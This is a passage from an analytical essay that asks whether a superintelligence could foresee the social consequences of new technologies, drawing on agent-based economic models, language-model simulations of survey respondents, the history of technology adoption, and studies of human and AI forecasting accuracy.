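The proof assumes that the forecaster knows how people will react. In the first example, someone could find the right number by trial and error. Publishing 30 leads to a loss of 15, publishing 15 leads to a loss of 22.5, and publishing each new result as the next forecast gets closer to 20. But a town goes through its decline only once, so the forecaster would have to learn from how other towns reacted to other forecasts. A machine could avoid the problem by keeping its forecasts secret, at least until it acted on them.

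### Austria, person by person

An *agent-based model* simulates individual people and firms and adds up what they do. Rust recounts that a team led by Guy Orcutt tried and failed to build a model of the American economy from the bottom up in the early 1960s. *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models* (2024) credits Barbara Bergmann with the first agent-based model of a whole economy to use real data, which she published in 1974. Her model could reproduce the main American statistics for 1967 to 1970.

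Poledna, Miess and colleagues (2023), in *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model*, built a much larger model of Austria's economy. It has an agent for every resident, of whom about 4.7 million are economically active and 4.1 million are not. It also includes the country's firms, which belong to 62 industries. The agents follow simple rules when they shop, hire, invest and borrow. They expect growth and inflation to follow a simple pattern, which they re-estimate as new figures arrive.

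Poledna and colleagues started the model, which simulates nearly nine million people, from each of 39 quarters between 2010 and 2019. They ran it 500 times from each start and compared the average forecast with what happened over the next three years. They also tested other models, including a vector autoregression, a statistical model that here uses eight equations to predict eight economic series from their values one quarter earlier. The agent-based model tended to have smaller errors for GDP, especially further ahead, but the difference was not statistically significant. Ten years of data may be too little to detect a modest advantage.

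Even this model covers only part of the Austrian economy. Imports, exports and government spending follow trends that the researchers estimated separately, so the simulated Austrians cannot affect them. The researchers also used revised data that a forecaster would not have had at the time. For example, the tables showing what industries buy from one another appear four or five years late.

Those tables may matter more than the simulated people. *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (2026) reports similarly good forecasts for Austria from a model that needs about 183,000 times less simulation, measured as agents multiplied by steps. It concludes that the accuracy comes mostly from the table of purchases between industries and hardly at all from the rules for how agents behave. Simon had cited the same kind of table as evidence that economies are nearly decomposable.

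If this result holds outside Austria, a forecaster can leave out most of the detail about individuals and lose little accuracy in forecasts a few years ahead. The result gives less reason for confidence about the effects of new technology, because a table of purchases describes existing supply chains. Driverless lorries, for example, would change who buys what from whom.

Investment, which includes firms' spending on new equipment, also seems hard to predict. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (2024) tested an improved version of the Austrian model on the years 2015 to 2018. The improved model predicted consumption well, but neither it nor the models it was compared with predicted investment well.

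Hommes and Poledna make the most ambitious claim in *Forecasting economic crises*. They report that their agent-based model of the euro area produces the start of the Great Recession without any outside shock and forecasts better than standard models. This is impressive if it is right, because standard models failed to predict the 2008 crisis. But Hommes and Poledna built their model after that crisis, when they already knew what a good model would have to reproduce, so the next crisis will be a better test.

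### Interviews with a thousand Americans

Language models can act as agents that respond to anything a modeller can describe, including situations that simple rules don't cover. *Generative Agents* (2023) placed 25 of these agents in a simulated village for two simulated days and tracked how news of a party and of a candidate for mayor spread among them. The agents' behaviour was often believable, but there was no real village to compare it with.

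Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, compared simulations of people with the people themselves. An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours, and the participants also answered surveys, played games for money and took part in five experiments. The researchers then gave a language model what they knew about each person, leaving out the questions they were testing, and asked it to answer as that person would. The latest version of the study uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

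| How the answers to a general social survey were predicted | Correct |
|---|---|
| Everyone gets the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Simulation from age, sex, race and similar facts | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Smaller model, also trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The same person, asked again two weeks later | 79.5% |

People don't always give the same answer twice, so 79.5 per cent is a reasonable target for accuracy. With the interviews and surveys, the simulation closed about two-thirds of the gap between guessing the most common answer and reaching that target. When interviews were the only source, discarding a random 80 per cent of each interview lowered accuracy only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent.

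This kind of data is cheap compared with the brain scans that an emulation would need. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments. At that rate, paying all of Austria's roughly 7.5 million adults to take part would cost about $450 million. A government could easily afford that, although the answers would gradually go out of date.

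The simulations were much worse at predicting what people did with money. In the games, the best-informed simulation had an average error of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting that everyone would make the average choice would have given an error of 0.28. The participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their original ones by 0.21. The simulated people stayed too close to the choices that would earn them the most. This is a serious weakness for economic forecasting, which depends on predicting what people do with their money.

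In the experiments, the same simulation overestimated effect sizes by a median factor of 4.9. It was much better at telling large effects from small ones, with a correlation of 0.92 between simulated and real effect sizes, though five experiments are too few to be sure of this. A forecaster could correct a consistent overestimate by dividing by the right number, but would need experiments on real people to find that number.

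The simulated people were also too alike. Their answers to the survey questions varied only 87 per cent as much as real answers, and only 70 per cent as much when the simulation used basic facts such as age and sex. This matters when a small minority starts a large change. Suppose people would join a campaign against driverless lorries only if their hostility to the lorries were more than two standard deviations above the average. If views follow a bell curve, 2.3 per cent of the real population would join, compared with 1.1 per cent of the better simulated population and only 0.2 per cent of the cruder one. A forecaster who relied on either simulation might not predict the campaign or any law that resulted from it.

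### Societies of language models

Better general-purpose models don't necessarily simulate people better. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) describes Chiron, a system trained on 63 social science studies and tested on 15 others. Chiron's error in reproducing the spread of human answers was 0.076, compared with 0.125 to 0.164 for the other models.

The three frontier models in the test exaggerated effects more than the smaller open-weight model that served as the starting point. Effect size was measured by Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of answers within the groups. The average error in d was 0.8 for the smaller model and between 1.3 and 3.9 for the frontier models. Much of this may be because the frontier models' answers varied so little, since dividing by a very small spread gives a very large d. In one study,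 all three frontier models gave identical answers every time within each experimental condition.

A plausible explanation is that companies train their best models to give good answers, while real crowds give all sorts of answers, including bad ones. A superintelligence could presumably get around this by building a specialised simulator like Chiron. It would need data on human behaviour to train the simulator, as Chiron's developers did.

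Even specialised systems still have trouble with new questions. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports that its system correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. On held-out questions from types of survey it had trained on, the system put about 4.5 per cent of respondents in the wrong answer category, compared with 5.1 per cent for a statistical model. But on new questions its error was 4.7 per cent, while two alternatives had errors of 3.3 and 3.7 per cent.

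Most of these tests ask simulated people questions one at a time. There is less evidence for the third premise, which is about what happens when people affect each other. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) notes that changing the format of a simulated person's description, but not its meaning, can shift results by tens of percentage points. It also says that no released system compares interacting agents with human data while also testing for this sensitivity and for answers the model has already seen in training. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) is a step towards better checks. It uses eleven tests to compare nine language models with twenty sources of human data, and includes simple statistical populations as controls so researchers can see whether a language model adds anything.

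Long simulations are harder still. *SocioVerse2* (2026) acknowledges that the cost of running today's best models limits both how many people researchers can simulate and for how long. Falling prices will ease that limit, but checking the results will remain difficult. Researchers can wait thirty years to check a thirty-year simulation, or they can test it on past events, which the language model's training data already covers. *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (2026) gives its simulated consumers only information available at the time of each forecast, but the underlying model may still have learned what happened next during training. A stricter test would be to train a model only on texts written before 1900 and use it to predict how the motor car would change towns. That model would have far less training data than today's models,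 so its failure would be weak evidence about what a superintelligence could foresee.

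## Why the consequences of new technologies take decades to see

A machine that can't simulate what a new technology will do has to wait and watch, and the fourth premise of the bounded-simulation argument is that it will have to wait for decades. This premise combines the claim that the consequences arrive slowly with the claim that nobody can work them out in advance. *On the Importance of Monitoring and Directing Progress in AI* (Prediger, 2017) comes close to making both claims. Prediger argues that societies are too complex for anyone to anticipate a technology's consequences accurately enough, so regulators have to monitor what happens and adjust the rules as the effects become clearer. New ideas usually take several years to gain general acceptance, and sometimes generations.

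The two claims need different evidence. Slow changes may be easy to foresee, and an effect that nobody could have foreseen may arrive quickly.

### Popper and tomorrow's knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper believed that logic alone rules out predicting the course of history. His target in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) was theories, such as Marxism, that claim to have found the laws of historical development. The core of his argument is short:

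1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

*Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”* (McDonough, 2021) gives the example of Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation from the population trends of his day. Malthus could not have known what people would later learn about growing food and limiting births.

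Popper defended the second step by saying that if knowledge grows, nobody can know today what people will only know tomorrow. He accepted that this was not a proof, as *Can we predict the future course of history?* explains, but said he had a separate, formal proof that no predictor, "whether a human scientist or a calculating machine", can predict its own future results by scientific methods. *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) similarly argues that a universe with only one possible future may be predictable from outside but not from inside.

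Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the second step is true only by definition, because a discovery that someone correctly predicts no longer counts as future knowledge. A professor could tell students that they won't be able to answer the exam questions they can't answer, and this would be true even if the exam had no such questions. The article accepts that people will probably make many discoveries that nobody anticipated, but denies that logic proves it.

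People also sometimes foresee a technology in outline. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) gives two examples. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuel could drive a rocket fast enough for space travel, 41 years before a rocket reached space. In 1945 Arthur C. Clarke described satellites that would relay radio and telephone signals around the world, about 19 years before any were working. Epoch AI concedes that it chose these cases to make its point. Clarke also got an important detail wrong. He imagined the satellites as crewed space stations, partly because someone would have to replace the valves in the radio equipment. The transistor was not invented until 1947.

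Popper's argument applies only partly to a machine that makes the discoveries itself. Suppose a superintelligence starts looking for a better lorry battery on Monday and will find the right material on Friday. It can't name the material on Monday, because then the search would already be over. But it can choose to look for a battery rather than a drug, and it can estimate its chance of success. On Friday, it can keep the discovery secret while it works out how cheap batteries would change the freight industry. Popper's argument doesn't rule out that prediction, because the machine already knows about the battery.

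A machine with rivals couldn't count on having this time, since another laboratory might release the same battery on Saturday. Laboratories also don't produce all the knowledge that shapes a technology's effects. Hauliers would have to learn which routes suit driverless lorries, insurers what the accidents cost, and thieves how to stop a lorry with nobody in it. The machine doesn't make those discoveries, so it has to guess them as a human forecaster would, though it may be much better at guessing.

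Popper ruled out predicting history only to the extent that new knowledge may influence it. He thought social scientists could still predict that certain developments would follow under certain conditions. So they could forecast the effects of driverless lorries, assuming no other major invention intervenes. Such a forecast might be useful for ten years but not for fifty.

### Forty years of electric motors

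Electricity is the standard example of a technology that people had to learn to use. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor cite the economic historian Paul David, who studied how electricity spread through American factories. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but the benefits of electricity took nearly forty years to show up in productivity statistics.

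In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. Many owners who bought electric motors used them to turn the same shaft, which saved some coal and changed little else. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines on one floor in the order of the work, instead of crowding them around a shaft. This required new buildings, training and ways of organising work, and owners were reluctant to abandon old factories that still ran well.

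David's history is good evidence that large effects can come slowly, but a careful observer could have learned about this one much sooner. By 1901 the electrical engineer Francis Crocker was explaining that firms had bought electric motors to save coal and then found other savings nobody had promised. A machine that studied those firms might have forecast the later gains about twenty years before they appeared in national statistics, though it would still have had to wait for the first firms to try the motors.

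In 2010, the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn measured adoption lags more widely, using data on 15 technologies in 166 countries over almost two centuries. They found that, on average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and that newer technologies spread faster than older ones. Many poor countries adopted each technology long after rich ones did, so the average overstates how long an observer has to wait for the first evidence of a technology's effects. For example, someone who wanted to predict how the telephone would affect Kenya could have started with its effects in Britain, though the countries differed in many ways.

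### A safe refrigerant

Sometimes even the early users of a technology see no warning signs. In 1928 Thomas Midgley and his colleagues, working for General Motors, developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) for refrigerators. Most refrigerant gases at the time were poisonous or flammable, but CFCs were neither.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would drift up into the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them apart. This would release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported that more than a third of the ozone above their Antarctic station was disappearing each spring.

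The danger therefore went unnoticed for 46 years, until Molina and Rowland found it by calculation, 11 years before anyone reported the losses over Antarctica. Much of what they needed was laboratory data on how fast certain chemicals react, which chemists can collect before a product is widely used. A superintelligence in 1930 might have found the danger within a few years, if it had thought to look.

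A superintelligence might still have been wrong about where the ozone damage would be worst. Molina and Rowland expected the ozone layer to thin gradually and didn't foresee the Antarctic hole, which depends on reactions on the surfaces of icy clouds. Better use of existing data would have helped too. A NASA satellite had recorded the low ozone readings before 1985, but its software had flagged them as probable errors.

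Social effects are harder to predict than chemical ones. Chlorine destroys ozone in a laboratory flask much as it does in the sky, but nobody can test in a laboratory how a town will respond when lorry drivers no longer stop there.

### Too early to know, too late to change

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma in preventing such harm. While a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, the technology has become part of the economy, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge noted that an early British royal commission on the motor car thought the car's most serious problem was dust from untarred roads. When planners later understood what cars did to cities, millions of people already lived in suburbs where they needed a car.

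CFCs were a fairly easy case. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut production, and manufacturers found substitutes. But CFCs stay in the air for decades, and scientists don't expect the Antarctic ozone layer to recover until the 2060s.

Even imperfect foresight can make the dilemma less severe. Suppose driverless freight will deprive 10 of 100 towns of their main employer. Helping a town attract other employers beforehand costs £2 million, and rescuing it afterwards costs £15 million. A government that can't tell which towns are at risk would pay £200 million to help all of them beforehand, so it is cheaper to wait and pay £150 million to rescue the ten. Now suppose a forecaster can pick out 40 towns that include nine of the ten. The government pays £80 million to help those 40 beforehand and £15 million to rescue the one that was missed. The total is £95 million, which is £55 million less than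 the cost of waiting, even though 31 of the 40 forecasts were false alarms.

Collingridge advised people to prefer technologies that they can correct cheaply when they turn out badly. A government might, for instance, license driverless lorries for five years at a time. Such licences reduce the need for foresight, but they help only if the harm becomes visible before hauliers have rebuilt their business around the lorries.

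### Invention, equipment and adjustment

A superintelligence might shorten the wait by speeding up the changes themselves, but how much depends on how long each step takes. Suppose driverless lorries take 50 years to have their full effect: 10 years for engineers to invent a reliable one, then 25 for hauliers to replace their lorries and rebuild their depots, and another 15 for people to move house, change jobs and rewrite the law.

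| What becomes ten times faster | Invention | Equipment | Social adjustment | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 25 | 15 | 50 |
| Invention | 1 | 25 | 15 | 41 |
| Invention and equipment | 1 | 2.5 | 15 | 18.5 |
| Everything | 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 5 |

Making invention ten times faster saves only nine years. Even if invention took no time, the wait would be 40 years. Speeding up construction as well brings the total down to 18.5 years, most of which is social adjustment. If social adjustment can't go any faster, the total can't fall below 15 years, however fast the other two stages become.

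These figures are illustrative and assume that each stage begins when the previous one ends. In practice the stages overlap. Some towns would lose trade while most lorries still had drivers, so an observer would have useful evidence long before the fiftieth year. Later stages also affect earlier ones. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that companies improve their products by seeing how people use them, so slow adoption can delay invention.

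People can sometimes change their habits quickly. The economists Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis estimated that Americans worked from home on about 7 per cent of paid working days in 2019 and about 60 per cent in May 2020. Laptops and video calls were already common, and the pandemic gave people a strong reason to use them. But the effects on office rents, city-centre shops and where people chose to live took years to emerge, so an observer in June 2020 could see the new habits but not what they would do to cities.

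### A century in a decade

Narayanan and Kapoor expect every stage to stay slow for AI. They argue this would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, because most of the effects come from using AI rather than inventing it. AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself, mastered chess in a few hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but took more than two decades because a crash is much worse than a lost game. Also, much of what organisations know is unwritten, so developers may have to repeat the learning process in each industry, or even each firm.

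They also found that institutions rarely use the latest methods for important decisions about individuals. They and two colleagues examined about 50 systems that predict such things as crime or child maltreatment, and most rely on statistical techniques that are decades old. A newer, more complex tool shows one reason for caution. The software company Epic built it to warn hospitals about sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made.

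The sepsis tool is weaker evidence for the fourth premise than it first appears, because a careful reader of its list of inputs could have predicted the failure that hospitals discovered by using it. A superintelligence would presumably avoid mistakes like this one. It would have much more trouble predicting how doctors' habits will change after ten years of relying on such warnings.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues that change could be much faster, and that a century's worth of technological progress at recent rates is more likely than not to happen in a decade. It estimates that this would require total research effort to grow about 600-fold over the ten years, or 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. In its conservative scenario, research effort grows about ten-million-fold in the decade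 after AI matches human researchers, far more than either requirement.

The allowance for experiments is the weakest part of this calculation because, as Kelly argued, more intelligence doesn't speed up a slow biological process. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* replies that researchers with unlimited time to think could design much better experiments, run more of them at once and get more out of old data. In some fields, including parts of the social sciences, they could often replace experiments with simulations. The paper also argues that overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics and computer science could advance rapidly even if medicine didn't advance at all.

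The first two replies are good. The reply about simulation assumes much of what the bounded-simulation argument denies, at least about society. The reply about averages is correct, but it changes the prediction. A decade that produced a century's worth of theorems and software would affect a freight town very differently from one that also produced a century's worth of new vehicles, houses and medicines.

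The paper also predicts that equipment will arrive much faster. Once robots can build factories and more robots, it suggests, industrial output might double every few years or even every few months. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Damon Binder that an economy with abundant robot labour could double a simple solar power system within weeks. Estimates like this are more useful than general claims about the power of intelligence, because someone can check the engineering. Epoch AI complains that hardly anyone makes them. People have thought much more about how capable AI might become than about how difficult particular technologies would be to build.

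Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, takes a position between these two in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. But he also lists things that limit what intelligence can achieve: the speed of the outside world, missing data, the complexity of some systems, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics. He expects a clever enough machine to get around many of these over time, but not the laws of physics. For example, measuring a drug's effect earlier might shorten a trial without making the disease progress faster. Finding early signs of a town's decline would similarly shorten the wait for social evidence.

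The widest gap is between Narayanan and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, in Bankless' *AI DEBATE* (2025). Narayanan expected change to take decades. Kokotajlo expected things to look fairly normal until superintelligence arrived, after which he thought the economy might become fully automated in about a year. He accepted that a superintelligence would still need to learn from real-world data and face physical bottlenecks, but argued that it would need less data than people do and get through the bottlenecks faster.

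Kokotajlo based his estimate on the Second World War, when American car factories switched to making aircraft. He supposed that superintelligences could make a similar conversion perhaps three to five times faster. The precedent is strong for equipment, since American factories made a few thousand military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944. It is weaker for social adjustment, since the government was the main customer and knew what it wanted, and most people accepted the disruption because of the war. The conversion also drew many women into factory work, and historians still disagree about how much that changed women's employment after the war.

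Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disputes like this one are largely about how to interpret the history of technology rather than technical facts. They give the early example of the historian Henry Adams, who noticed in the early twentieth century that coal output kept doubling and proposed a general law of acceleration. He predicted that the rate of technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The failure of his forecast is a good reason to ask what might stop a trend from continuing, though it doesn't refute newer forecasts, which rest on different trends.

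The two sides disagree less about social adjustment than they seem to. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* stresses that people are hard to speed up and that many institutions keep rigid schedules. It disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor mainly about invention and equipment. In the driverless lorry example, Narayanan and Kapoor would expect a total nearer 50 years, while the paper's view of invention and equipment would suggest one nearer 18.5. Both figures are long enough for the fourth premise. Kokotajlo's view does threaten that premise, because if the whole economy changed in a year, a machine could see many of the consequences almost at once.

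### Thirty technologies at a time

Faster change would shorten the wait for any one technology, but it might make that technology's effects harder to identify. Suppose a major new technology appears every five years and society takes 15 years to adjust to each. At any time, society is adjusting to three of them, and three pairs might interact. If invention becomes ten times faster and adjustment doesn't speed up, society is adjusting to 30 technologies at once, and 435 pairs might interact.

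Most pairs probably don't matter, since driverless lorries, for example, have little to do with a new hearing aid. But if only one pair in a hundred matters, there are still about four important interactions to foresee, rather than probably none. An observer would also find it harder to identify causes. If a town declines while 30 technologies are spreading through it, driverless lorries may have contributed little to the decline.

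If adjustment also became ten times faster, society would again be adjusting to only three technologies at a time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues more generally that if every process in history sped up equally, the same events would simply happen sooner. The danger comes from speeding up some processes and not others. The paper compares this to living through the past century's technological changes while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Prediger similarly argues that instability becomes more likely as regulators have less time to observe and adapt.

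A superintelligence wouldn't run short of waking hours. It might benefit from the extra data, since it could learn more about how towns respond to change from 30 technologies than from three. But the people it studied would have less time to react to each change, and their behaviour in calmer decades might be a poor guide. Faster change therefore probably weakens the claim that the superintelligence must wait decades to see the consequences, but strengthens the claim that they will surprise it.

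### How fast AI itself is spreading

AI's spread is an early test of these views. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a survey from August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release, in which 40 per cent of American adults said they used generative AI. Personal computers had reached only 20 per cent adoption three years after they went on sale to the public. But most people used AI so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The comparison also exaggerates how readily people took up AI, since a computer was expensive and anyone can use a chatbot for free.

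Firms have adopted AI more slowly than individuals. In the US Census Bureau's regular survey of businesses, the share using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in the eight months to the summer of 2026. At that rate, about six percentage points a year, it would take nearly ten more years to reach 80 per cent. Adoption often speeds up in the middle, so it may take less time. But a firm may count as a user long before it has reorganised its work around AI, the step that took factories so long with electricity.

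Even where AI speeds up work, the effects may take longer to reach the public. If AI writes the code for a product, for example, someone still has to decide what to build, check that it works and persuade people to try it. In the Bankless debate, Narayanan suggested that AI might eventually write most code while software engineers concentrated on finding out what each client needs. He expected such changes to take roughly a couple of decades. They may come sooner, because newer AI systems can do more of the checking themselves.

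## How far ahead people and AI systems have forecast

A machine has to wait only for the effects it can't forecast. Nobody can yet measure how much a superintelligence would foresee, but researchers have scored people's forecasts of world events since the 1980s and AI systems' forecasts for the past few years.

They usually use the *Brier score*. This is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. For a forecast of 80 per cent:

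The event happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04

The event doesn't happen: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. Suppose 30 of the 100 freight towns decline. A forecaster who gave every town a 30 per cent chance gets an average score of 0.21. A better-informed forecaster might give 50 risky towns a 50 per cent chance each and 50 safer ones 10 per cent. If 25 of the risky towns and five of the safer ones decline, that forecaster scores 0.17. Both forecasters' probabilities matched how often the towns declined, but the second set contained more information about which towns would decline. Scores also depend on how hard the questions are, so comparisons are fair only between people who answered the same questions.

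### Experts and the distant future

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known study of expert forecasts from the mid-1980s to 2003. He collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Most questions offered three outcomes, such as whether a country's growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same. On average, the experts did worse than someone who gave all three outcomes an equal chance, and worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner write that the experts' accuracy fell towards chance about five years out.

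Some people do much better. *Superforecasters* are the most accurate few per cent of entrants in tournaments that an American intelligence agency funded from 2011 to 2015. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. All of these forecasts looked less than a year ahead.

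A 2023 study by Tetlock and three colleagues tested much longer forecasts. In 1988 and 1997, experts had estimated the chances that particular countries would acquire nuclear weapons, or that national borders would change, within 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists in nuclear proliferation forecast it more accurately than generalists did. Specialists had no such advantage in forecasting border changes, and the accuracy of those forecasts also fell faster as they looked further ahead.

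The result on nuclear weapons is some evidence against the strong version of the bounded-simulation argument. If specialist knowledge can improve forecasts over such long periods, a superintelligence with far more knowledge might improve them further. But Tetlock's team chose subjects that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance, and a major new technology is probably harder to forecast.

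Forecasts of technology have a mixed record. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. The list included pocket telephones, but also artificial moons to light large areas at night. In 2002 Richard Albright reported that about 80 per cent of the forecasts about computers and communications had been right, compared with fewer than half of those in other fields. Computing costs fell steadily for decades, which gave forecasters a trend to extend. The list was mostly about inventions rather than their effects, and someone could have predicted the pocket telephone without foreseeing what it would do to family life.

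The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts that 169 people made in 2022 on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall, and both groups badly underestimated AI progress. On average, superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave an 8.6 per cent chance. Two companies' systems reached that standard in July 2025.

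According to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. One explanation it gives is that good forecasters usually start from how often something has happened before and adjust slightly, which may work badly for a technology without close precedents. A more charitable explanation in the post is that all AI capabilities tend to advance together, so the many failed forecasts may amount to one large mistake.

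### Lives, songs and posts

Forecasts may be bad because of the forecasters or because nobody could predict the subject well. The Fragile Families Challenge, a contest, helps to separate these explanations because 160 teams worked on the same rich data. They had 12,942 variables on 4,242 American families, covering the years from a child's birth to age nine, and had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had faced eviction.

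The organisers scored the entries on families whose outcomes they had kept secret. They used R², which is 0 for a forecaster who always guesses the average and 1 for a perfect one. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes.

Better methods alone would probably not have helped much, since the teams tried many and the best barely beat the simple four-fact model, but better data might have. In 2024 several of the organisers reported on interviews with 40 of the families, which suggested that the surveys had missed some important facts and that there were too few families to learn from. Longer questionnaires and larger samples would reduce both problems. But some errors came from events after the child turned nine, which no earlier survey could have recorded.

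In *Exploring Limits to Prediction in Complex Social Systems* (2016), Travis Martin, Jake Hofman and colleagues used data on hundreds of millions of Twitter posts to predict, before each post went out, how widely it would spread. Their best model explained less than half of the variation, and most of its accuracy came from data on how widely the same person's earlier posts had spread. In their simulations of posts spreading through an artificial network, a forecaster who knew exactly how appealing each post was could do much better, but even a small error in judging its appeal considerably reduced the best accuracy possible.

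An experiment from 2006 shows how such a ceiling can arise. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let more than 14,000 visitors to a website listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. They divided most of the visitors into eight groups and showed them how often earlier members of their own group had downloaded each song. One song ranked 26th among visitors who saw no download counts, but first in one group and 40th in another. The songs were identical and the groups were similar, so studying them beforehand would not have shown which group would make that song a hit. Some things were still predictable, because the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well.

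A forecaster can often beat this kind of ceiling by waiting a little. In 2014 Justin Cheng and colleagues tried to predict whether a Facebook photo already shared five times would reach ten shares. They were right nearly 80 per cent of the time, when guessing would have been right half the time. This supports the claim that a machine must observe some effects, but it also suggests the wait could be short. If events in towns are similarly predictable from their early stages, a superintelligence might need to see only the first few depots close.

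### AI against the superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI forecasts with those of superforecasters and the public. Epoch AI explains that the benchmark's questions are about events whose outcomes nobody yet knows, so the systems can't have learned the answers in training. Some questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. A program generates the others from databases on subjects such as share prices and armed conflicts.

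In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems had scores statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the answers of several language models. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a difference at least this large in the same direction would arise by chance 41 per cent of the time. On the market questions, which more often concern one-off events, it ranked above the superforecasters.

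These scores are consistent with equal accuracy but don't prove it. The superforecasters last made forecasts for ForecastBench in 2024, so the institute has to estimate statistically how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* compares this to a race that one side left two years ago. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute also accepts that the estimate becomes less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

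The market questions also come with a current market price, which a system can copy. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) tested the 527 forecasters on the leaderboard as of 11 August and, after allowing for the number of tests, found none that had clearly beaten the price. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters came closest. A high rank on these questions is therefore weak evidence that a system can forecast better than the market.

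ForecastBench includes some questions about dates up to ten years away, but it only began in 2024. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, most of the questions with known answers are those with the shortest horizons. A new system enters a preliminary ranking after about ten days and the main ranking after 50. The claim of parity therefore applies mainly to forecasts weeks or months ahead.

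Entrants in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on a forecasting website, predict events up to four months ahead. On 5 September 2026 an AI won it for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Hindustan Times reports that hundreds of entrants forecast things like the price of Brent crude and whether an American state or EU country would restrict data-centre development. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning system, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

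Entrants earned the most points by being closest to the truth for longest, which probably favours a machine that can revise every forecast day and night. The people in the contest were also not necessarily the world's best forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the competing AI companies, describes such recent results as "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head contests. Metaculus has also run stricter contests. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's results, reports that a team of its top human forecasters beat a team of the best bots in all four quarterly comparisons from mid-2024 to mid-2025. The smallest lead could have been luck, and AI has improved a lot since then.

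### Thirty ventures on Kickstarter

Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, tested a kind of forecast that investors make. They chose 30 American technology projects that were raising money on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site where each campaign lasts several weeks. Forecasters read an anonymous summary of each project, about 500 words long, and predicted which would raise the most. The forecasters finished by 2 November 2025, while the campaigns were still running.

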